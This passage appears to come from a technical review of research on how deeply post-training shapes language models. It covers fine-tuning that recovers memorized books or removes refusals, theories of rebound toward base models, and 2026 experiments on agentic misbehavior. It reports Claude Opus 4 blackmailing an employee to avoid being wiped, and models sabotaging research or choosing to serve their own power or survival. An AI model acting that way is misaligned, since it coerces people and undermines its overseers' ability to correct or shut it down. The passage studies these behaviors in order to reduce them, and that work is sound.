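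The same version breaks down the coverage by run length. For authors outside the fine-tuning data, 77% of the covered words fell in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% in runs of 50 or more, so on average roughly 3% of a book appeared in runs long enough to satisfy Cooper's standard comfortably. The share varied widely between books, and in GPT-4o's output, runs of at least 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*. Cooper accepts that the long runs are genuine and that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text, but disputes how much of a typical book it recovers.

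The most useful result on reversion comes from Llama-3.1-405B, because its base model is public. On the books that Liu and colleagues tested, coverage reached 92% in the base model, with a run of up to 2,680 words. Coverage was 10.5% to 24.5% after post-training, and 50% to 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami. The measure has problems, so the order of these figures is more reliable than their size. Post-training had suppressed the memorized text without deleting it, and fine-tuning made much of it accessible again.

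Fine-tuning removed one restriction that post-training had imposed, but the models still followed instructions, like the compliant version of gpt-oss-120b. When given an instruction, they wrote a passage about the events in it.

### The theory of elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that post-training is easy to undo because pretraining uses so much more data. They call language models elastic, meaning that a simple operation, using far less data than post-training did, can bring a model's behavior back to within a fixed distance of what it was before post-training.

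The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. Such a program gives short codes to tokens that the model expects and long codes to surprising ones. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Added up over a text, this is the training loss in different units, and a model that predicts well also compresses well. Ji and colleagues treat everything a model has trained on as a single collection to compress. If Dᵢ is one of the datasets in it, |Dᵢ| its size and pᵢ the probability that it gives to some continuation, the probability in the whole collection is

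p = Σ |Dᵢ| · pᵢ / Σ |Dᵢ|.

A model of limited size can't fit every dataset perfectly, and it saves the most bits by fitting the largest one. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that directs its resources to its one big city before its villages.

Their main theorem concerns three datasets: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller post-training data D₂, and an even smaller set of new data D₃. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how badly the model compresses D₁ and D₂. Then

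dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), with dγ₁/dl > 0 and dγ₂/dl > 0,

where Θ means that the two sides are equal up to a constant factor. In words, adding new data makes the model worse on both older datasets, but it gets worse on the post-training data about k times as fast. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as post-training, a disturbance that costs 0.001 bits per token on the pretraining data costs about 1 bit on the post-training data.

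Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, and the weaker spring stretches further. The size of a dataset, |Dᵢ|, corresponds to a spring's stiffness, and ΔKLᵢ, the change in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset, corresponds to how far the spring stretches. The product |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ is the same for each dataset.

One of the theorem's simplifying assumptions is that the probabilities of different responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the theory's main limitation. They define γ as a constant minus the compression rate, which would make a higher value better, but they interpret a higher value as worse. This slip doesn't affect the factor of k.

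A more serious problem is that the theorem does not account for the order of training. It describes a model that fits all three datasets together, whereas real developers train on one after another. Suppose that a refusal follows a certain kind of request 2% of the time in the pretraining data and 98% of the time in the post-training data, and that there is a thousand times as much pretraining data. The formula for the combined data gives a refusal rate of (1,000 · 0.02 + 0.98)/1,001, or 2.1%, so post-training would have had almost no effect in the first place. Real post-training works partly because it comes last. If the latest data have such a strong influence, that also explains why the next round of fine-tuning can undo post-training so easily, and the explanation need not involve the amount of pretraining data.

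### Experiments on resistance and rebound

Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, which they call resistance, is that moving a model back toward its original state should be easier than moving it further away. They fine-tuned three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saved three checkpoints per run. Then they trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones, and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, though the difference ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

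The consistency is impressive, but the loss also depends on how predictable the answers are. If earlier checkpoints produced more predictable answers, training on those answers would give a lower loss from any starting point. A later checkpoint has also passed through the earlier one's state, so returning to that state may be easy for reasons unrelated to pretraining.

The second prediction, rebound, is that the further post-training has moved a model, the faster it should return. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples (favorable film reviews or safe answers), then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples (unfavorable reviews or unsafe answers). The models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than the others'. After a steep initial drop, the scores leveled off.

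Ji and colleagues explain the steep drop as a return to the pretraining distribution, and the plateau as resistance to moving beyond it. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The TinyLlama result is the best support for the theory, under which rebound should depend on the amount of pretraining data.

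These experiments measure sentiment and safety scores, whereas elasticity is defined in terms of distance from the base model. A film review can be as negative as the base model's average review and still read quite differently. Training on negative examples also lowers the score by itself, so the experiments can't separate that effect from any lasting influence of pretraining.

### A pull toward pretraining or ordinary forgetting

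Neural networks generally get worse at old tasks when they train on new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM* (2026) cites evidence that continued pretraining makes instruction-tuned models forget how to follow instructions. Continued pretraining is a fairly good description of Morris's procedure, and forgetting requires no special attraction to the base model. Forgetting and elasticity make the same prediction when the new data resemble the pretraining data. But when the new data resemble neither pretraining nor post-training data, elasticity predicts movement toward the base model, while forgetting predicts only movement away from the chat model.

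Huang and colleagues derive a rebound effect without referring to the amount of pretraining data. In the simplest case of their theory, the effect on a model's probability s of giving an aligned answer is proportional to

−s · C₊ + (1 − s) · C₋,

where C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are in aligned and unaligned answers. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 1 if a single token is certain and close to 0 if many are equally likely. With s = 0.9 and both concentrations at 0.5, the result is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.40, a push away from alignment. With s = 0.1, it is +0.40, an equal push toward it. If the aligned answers become more uniform, so that C₊ rises to 0.8, the push at s = 0.9 grows to −0.67.

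This expression covers only half of what happens in training. A step of supervised fine-tuning moves the model's predictions toward the training data and away from what the model currently predicts. Huang and colleagues call these two parts the driving force and the rebound force. The rebound force makes any strongly established behavior easier to reverse, whether or not the behavior came from post-training. It doesn't pull the model back to its base on its own, because the two parts cancel and nothing changes when the data match the model's predictions.

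Their experiments fit this account. They started from base models that had been trained only briefly to follow instructions. They trained some to be safe and then unsafe, and others to be misaligned and then benign. Both groups quickly returned to about where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. Elasticity would predict the same result, because both groups started close to the base model.

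Huang and colleagues also varied the diversity of the safety data. Models that had learned to refuse with a fixed template lost their safety faster than models that had learned from varied refusals, even when the second stage used Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. The pretraining data was the same size in each case, so its size can't explain the difference. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret, however, because the models had already trained on Alpaca in the first stage. Training on it again may have restored an earlier state instead of revealing an independent force that undoes safety training.

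Bach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, since they measured how far the fine-tuned models were from both the base model and the chat model. They calculated the size of each harmless Dolly example's gradient, which measures how strongly the example would push the chat model's weights. They then trained separate copies on the examples with the largest gradients, those with moderate gradients, and a random selection.

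| Model | Examples used | Divergence from the base model | Divergence from the chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

In both models, the copies that had moved furthest from the chat model were also the closest to the base model. There would be no reason to expect this if fine-tuning had moved them in an arbitrary direction, so the result suggests that it pulled them toward the base model. But harmless fine-tuning moved the Llama copies only a small part of the way, leaving them several times closer to the chat model than to the base model.

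The models may move toward the base model simply because they learn to give shorter answers. Bach and colleagues found that the examples with the largest gradients were mostly tasks with short answers, such as classification, where a chat model would normally write at length. Training on them teaches the model to be brief. If the base model is less wordy than the chat model, brevity alone will bring the trained copy closer to it. Bach and colleagues also checked whether these gradients pointed from the chat model's weights back toward the base model's. In the last layer they did so slightly more than moderate gradients, with cosine similarities of 0.119 against 0.104 in one part of Qwen and 0.104 against 0.102 in one part of Llama. In the middle layers there was no difference.

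Elasticity also doesn't explain why training that has been undone still affects how a model responds to later training. In a third stage, Huang and colleagues took models whose safety training they had reversed and trained them on the safety data again. They chose checkpoints whose scores had returned to about the level of the pretrained model, so all the models started with roughly the same behavior. The longer a model's original safety training had lasted, the faster it became safe again. Similarly, a few steps of training could bring back misaligned behavior after a model had apparently recovered. A model can therefore match its base model on a behavioral test while its weights still retain effects of its earlier training.

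## How much post-training adds to a model

If a little fine-tuning can remove much of what post-training did, post-training may have added little. Researchers have debated this idea, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, since 2023. At first they argued about how few examples post-training needs. More recently, they have tried to measure how much information it adds and asked whether reinforcement learning gives models abilities that their base models lacked.

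### The original hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." If so, the base model can already write good answers as well as other kinds of text, and a small set of examples should be enough to teach it which kind to write.

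"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested how much post-training adds by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without any learning from feedback. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. The workers judged its answer at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer it to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

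The model learned an assistant's manner better than its caution from the 1,000 examples. Only 13 of them dealt with toxic or malicious requests, and the model responded safely to just 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared a post-trained model with its base model token by token. They had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token, and checked how the base model ranked each choice after the same text. The base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot", while words that carried facts seldom changed. Lin and colleagues also showed that a fixed prompt with three well-styled examples could make some base models answer about as well as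 their post-trained versions.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so the chat model's earlier choices guided each prediction. In a 300-token answer, 7.8% is still about 23 tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose, and a single word such as "cannot" can determine whether the user gets an answer.

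### Style and skill

Both studies relied on judgments of open-ended answers, which can reward style over substance. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) demonstrated this with two copies of the Llama 3 8B base model, one fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples from *LIMA* and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They tested both on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems.

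| Training examples | Problems solved | Answers GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| General examples from *LIMA* | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

GPT-4o nearly always preferred the copy that was usually wrong. This weakens the original evidence considerably, at least for tasks with a right answer.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that performance P kept rising with the number of training examples D, roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. Style and formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors fell throughout. They conclude that the hypothesis is an oversimplification at best.

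But a rising curve doesn't show where the ability came from. The later examples may have taught the model to reason, or they may have made it more reliable at using an ability it already had. The original hypothesis can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't specify how much help a model can receive before an ability no longer counts as its own.

### Measuring a task by its shortest program

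Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague terms with a quantity. The complexity of a task T at a performance level δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

C(T, δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }.

If the program can also use a model with weights θ, the quantity becomes C(T, δ | θ). A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch has to process English, plan the steps and calculate the result, so it is presumably very long, but one that can call a language model may need little more than a prompt. The hypothesis is then that for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small when θ comes from a pretrained model.

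Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but every working program sets an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. One stores a prompt, another stores training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before answering, and the third stores new weights. They wrote the programs in Python and did not count standard libraries toward their length. They compressed any stored text using the model's own predictions.

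Without any adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and most of those bits were the Python script itself. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer programs did not improve the score substantially.

The researchers then compared Olmo 3 7B and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, before and after post-training. The table shows the best scores they could get from the pretrained versions and the length of the program each score required.

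| Pretrained model | Task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | School mathematics | 67.6% | 5 million bits (0.6 MB) |
| Olmo 3 7B | Following precise instructions | 68.5% | 25 million bits (3 MB) |
| SmolLM3 3B | School mathematics | 58.4% | 50 billion bits (6.2 GB) |

After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3 reaching 82.8% on the mathematics problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to achieve it.

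The size of the drop is less certain. SmolLM3's 50 billion bits are about enough to store all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program evidently contained a complete new model. The researchers put the mathematics training data at only 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should do as well at less than a thousandth of the length. Both models had also seen training data for both tasks during post-training, and the researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect.

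The definition resolves some of the earlier disagreement. The rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found are compatible with this version of the hypothesis, because a short program can achieve most of the possible performance even if the last few points require far more information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reject a narrower definition from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), which counts as superficial only what a model can do after changes to its output layer. They see no reason to exclude knowledge that is stored less directly, and training the output layer alone gave programs that were neither short nor accurate.

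### Small additions with large effects

A short program can still make an important difference, because its length measures only how much someone has to add to a model to get a certain behavior. The importance of the change depends on what the model does with the addition.

The base model OLMo 2 7B could hardly tell whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Laubrock fine-tuned copies of it on the same 20,000 conversations and 1,994 judgments of news texts, giving some copies the correct labels and others random ones. Each label is a choice between two words, so the two training sets differ by at most 1,994 bits, about the size of 250 characters of plain text.

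Laubrock used d′ to measure how well the answers separated the two kinds of text. It is 0 when the answers do no better than chance and negative when they do worse. On newspaper articles from another source, d′ was −0.06 after training with random labels and 2.18 after training with correct ones, which supplied fewer than 2,000 bits. On short chat messages, the correct labels lowered d′ from −0.21 to −0.58, because the features that distinguish AI-written news are unreliable in chats.

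Program length also doesn't include the work of finding the program. Olmo 3's developers used about 45 billion tokens in post-training, none of which counts toward the length of the short programs that work afterward. A task score is also an average over ordinary inputs, so two models with the same score may behave quite differently on rare ones. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and wrote of "adapted" rather than "aligned" models to avoid confusion with AI safety. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how much information it takes to give a model an assistant's caution or character.

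### Changes in the early layers

Laubrock's experiments from November 2026 traced one effect of post-training to a model's early layers, whereas some people take "superficial" to mean that post-training changes only the last steps of the computation. The base model of Apertus 1.5 8B had a d′ of 0.43 when judging whether a person or an AI had written textbook summaries. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it to −0.04. Combining the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers with the base model's last 24 gave −0.50, and the reverse combination gave 0.59. Swapping the early layers was thus enough to remove the base model's ability or restore it. Both results lie outside the range of the two original models, so combining layers has effects of its own, and the exact values mean little.

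Post-training can also correct a model's judgments. Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A simple classifier could perfectly separate true from false statements using the Apertus base model's internal states, but the model's own answers tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true, with a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

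Fine-tuning improved OLMo 2 from 0.80 to 3.36 on the same task, partly by changing how the model represented the statement. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's internal states for the statement into the base model at layer 12 of 32, the base model showed 82% of the improvement, even though its later layers were unchanged.

Laubrock considers this partial support for the hypothesis. As it predicts, the information needed for both judgments was present before post-training, but post-training changed far more than the format of the answers. The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment improved and the other got worse. For both models, it included thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a text came from an AI.

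### New abilities or old ones

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could add more than supervised fine-tuning does, because a model that learns from its own attempts may find a method that no demonstration contained. To check whether the base model already had an ability, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

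1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 1% chance on each attempt becomes 72% over 128 attempts.

Comparisons using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, can reverse as k grows. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 70 problems in a set of 100, and never solves the other 30. After reinforcement learning, it solves 60 of those 70 every time but never solves the other 10. Pass@1 rises from 3.5% to 60%, while pass@128 falls from about 70% to 60%.

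In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern on every mathematics benchmark they tried. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest competition problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for five of the six they could judge. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did let models solve new problems.

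*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the problems a model can no longer solve after training are ones the base model solved only occasionally. Training commits the model to one approach and discards others that sometimes worked. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that ordinary training seldom extends the range of problems a model can solve because a problem it never solves provides no successful attempt to reinforce.

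Comparisons of individual token predictions also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly draws out existing abilities. *Sparse but Critical* compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. Their predictions matched the base model's almost exactly at more than 83% of positions for one version and 98% for the other. The researchers also had the base model write solutions to competition problems, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed strongly.

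| Trained version | Accuracy of the base model alone | Share of tokens replaced | Accuracy with replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | 8% | 3.9% | Over 25% |
| DAPO | 8% | 7.8% | Over 44% |

These accuracies roughly match those of the trained models. Conversely, replacing 5% to 10% of the tokens in the trained models' text with the base model's tokens removed the entire gain. The trained models' preferred token was usually already among the base model's top three. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions, and *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise found that it shifted predictions more than reinforcement learning did. But the small share of replaced tokens understates what the training contributed, because the trained model had to process the whole solution to determine which tokens to replace and what to replace them with.

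*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that post-training can add new abilities. The researchers invented a small programming language and a family of puzzles to solve in it, so that no model could have seen either in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch, and then its success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%.

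The starting model had already gone through post-training, so this experiment doesn't compare reinforcement learning with a base model. Failing 12,800 times also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, since a model with a success rate of 1 in 50,000 could easily fail that many times. Still, an ability that rare before this training is new for practical purposes. In related tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder or recombined versions of familiar problems but did poorly when a problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

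*Rebellious Student* (2026) presents a training method that moves a model further from its base model. The method made tokens with a base probability below 0.1% the model's first choice over ten times as often as other methods did. The paper describes the result as genuinely new behavior, but an unlikely token is weak evidence of a new ability, because the base model might reach the same solution using different words.

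Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that both sides can be right, because the outcome depends on what the base model can already do. If it sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has mastered every step but never combines them, it may learn to do so if it occasionally succeeds during training. If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments on three small models, some models that reliably performed each step still learned nothing from reinforcement learning until a modest number of worked examples combining the steps had made complete solutions possible.

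Qu's account fits the other results well. In Yue and colleagues' comparison, the base models could solve most of the problems at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning made those successes more frequent. Sun and colleagues started with puzzles that the model never solved, and made progress only after partial credit had made it possible for the model to find solutions. These experiments used open models of at most 32 billion parameters and probably far less reinforcement learning than leading developers now use, so new abilities may be more common in the largest models.

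### Three senses of "shallow"

People who call post-training shallow may mean that it changes few weights, that it adds little information, or that it is easy to undo. None of these implies another. For example, ordinary fine-tuning can add little information even though it usually changes nearly every weight slightly. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that storing even one bit per weight for SmolLM3 takes 3 billion bits, whereas their largest training set is 30 million bits. The change from fine-tuning can therefore contain as little as a hundredth of a bit per weight.

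Two hypothetical cases show how the three meanings differ. In the first, someone replaces every weight of a model with random numbers that a short program generates from a fixed starting value. In the second, someone trains a small add-on to recite ten million random digits.

| Change | Weights changed | Information added | Effort to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing all weights with generated random numbers | All | A few thousand bits | Repeating the pretraining |
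| Teaching an add-on ten million random digits | None of the original weights, with under 1% as many new ones | About 33 million bits | Removing the add-on |

The first change adds almost no information but destroys the model. The second adds thousands of times as much, since random digits cannot be compressed, yet anyone can reverse it immediately by removing the add-on. Even if the developer had merged the add-on into the model's weights, a little training on other text would probably erase most of the digits.

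Adding a behavior and removing it are separate tasks, and the shortest programs for them can differ in length. The small update that turned gpt-oss-20b back into a text predictor therefore does not put an upper bound on how much OpenAI's post-training added. Similarly, a few harmful examples can remove a model's refusals even if the developer needed many thousands of examples to make it refuse the right requests.

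## Changing what a model falls back on

Developers can't demonstrate the right behavior for every situation in post-training, so a model may fall back on its pretraining prior even without a degenerate input. If a clear prompt in the correct chat format describes a situation that post-training left out, the model might act the way AI systems act in the stories and articles it trained on. If so, developers could make a model safer by changing that prior, and several groups tried to do so in 2026.

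### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, the model works as an agent with access to a company's emails. It learns that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, longer technical version) considers three explanations for such behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training for other abilities might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. The paper concludes that a gap was largely responsible, because the vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools.

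In a typical safety conversation, a user asks for something harmful and the model declines. Nobody asks for anything harmful in the blackmail scenario, so a model could be very good at refusing and still fail. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, based on Claude's pretraining data.

Kutasov and colleagues' most suggestive evidence comes from changing the AI's name. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. Post-training seems to have tied good behavior partly to a character named Claude. But the model misbehaved fairly often under its own name too, and it may have taken an unfamiliar name as a cue to play a role. The researchers also did not report how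 the base model behaves in this scenario, so the result doesn't show that the model reverted to base model behavior.

Other experiments tested whether more of the usual training would help. When Anthropic ran a scaled-down version of its safety training on a small Haiku-class model, misbehavior fell only slightly and soon leveled off, as one would expect if the data did not cover the situation. Kutasov and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reduced misbehavior, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. However, they used only training tasks that target harmlessness, so the experiment can't rule out a side effect of training for other abilities, such as coding.

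### Near-copies of the test

The obvious remedy was to train on similar situations. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then trained Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI did not use them. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior across three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

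| Additional training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with acceptable behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first set of near-copies made surprisingly little difference, although every response in it showed the desired behavior. Choosing responses with the reward model from Anthropic's training worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this reward model, like Claude, was bad at judging appropriate behavior in such situations.

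For the better set, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. These responses more often discussed the ethics of the choice instead of just ignoring the chance to do something wrong.

Anthropic's persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about the assistant's character, suggests why ethical explanations in training matter. Suppose the assistant might be either an agent with good values or one that behaves well only in scenarios like those in training. A response that only completes the task is equally likely from either agent, so thousands of them leave the odds unchanged. If an ethical explanation is 0.1% more likely from the agent with good values, 8,000 such explanations multiply the odds in its favor by 1.001^8000, or about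 3,000. These numbers are invented. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

The same ambiguity would explain why success on near-copies did not carry over to distant situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on near-copies and almost never blackmailed, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on near-copies also makes the test less useful for detecting a broader problem. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, but Haiku 4.5 had also trained on near-copies, so its score is weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

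In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the model discusses it without acting or using tools. This set had one twenty-eighth as many tokens as the largest set of near-copies, but training on it worked as well and led to better results on a broader assessment. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely better than with no additional training.

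Even superficial features of the training data can affect which situations the training covers. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues varied the developer's instructions in ordinary safety conversations and added descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Reinforcement learning then reduced misbehavior somewhat faster in the agent scenarios. The presence of tools may therefore be one of the cues that determine whether a model's safety training applies, much as the chat format is a cue to write as the assistant.

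### Stories about better machines

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior itself. They trained base models on synthetic documents that a language model had written to resemble pretraining data, and then on a modest set of ordinary chat transcripts. Fourteen million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AI systems significantly reduced misbehavior in the agent scenarios, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

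A larger collection combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the previous table because these experiments measured only blackmail, in models that had received little safety training. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. Models that behaved better at the start of reinforcement learning for harmlessness also remained better throughout it.

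These results show that pretraining-style documents can change how a model acts as an agent, but they do not prove that Claude's blackmail came from its pretraining data, because good examples might reduce the behavior whatever its cause. Training also did not fully establish the new character. The trained models answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and this difference persisted even in Opus 4.5.

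*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an online post, speculates that capable models may recognize such documents as fabrications, since nothing else in their training data refers to them, and come to mistrust their developers. This concern seems more serious for imitation news articles than for openly fictional stories.

### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

Anthropic trained existing base models on its documents. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) instead trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training data about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and acted either well or badly.

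They tested the models on 4,174 questions, 2,671 based on articles about AI safety and the rest on a textbook. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which is misaligned, such as serving the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The synthetic documents described situations from the article questions only. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, with post-training results for the article questions.

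| Pretraining data | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Accounts of badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Accounts of well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

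Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. In the base models, the good examples made a 36 percentage point difference on the article questions. After identical post-training, 22 points of it remained, or 25 when the prompt told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prior thus had a lasting effect, though not always in the expected direction, since the model that had seen accounts of badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary web text.

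Developers might get most of the benefit without repeating pretraining. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end reduced misaligned choices to 1% in the base model and 15% after post-training. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) likewise suggests that documents may have more influence when a model trains on them last.

It is less clear how far the effect extends, because the documents closely resembled the test. On average, each article question had about 2,800 documents describing similar situations. Results also improved on the textbook questions, which had no such documents, but the same language model had written both sets of questions in the same two-option form. When Tice and colleagues used fiction instead, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse. They acknowledge that similarity to the test may be the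 main reason their other documents worked, and a commenter on the LessWrong post for *Alignment Pretraining* makes the same guess.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether further training would return the models to their earlier behavior. They trained the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The rates of misaligned choices stayed about the same, whereas the elasticity theory of Ji and colleagues predicts a return toward the base model's behavior. However, the exercises were in chat format, so they may not have disturbed post-training as much as raw web text would. The good examples did not protect the models against harmful data, and all four gave broadly misaligned answers after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

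### OpenAI's attempt on a larger model

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (OpenAI, 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. After standard pretraining, one copy trained on 340 million tokens of text about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and one on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

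On the two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study and all three scored higher. The order disappeared on a more varied set of seven chat tests, which included deception in conversations adapted from real ChatGPT use. On five of them, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad examples performed about equally well. The copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being, and the copy trained on good examples did better on the blackmail test. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, the three copies' average scores were statistically indistinguishable.

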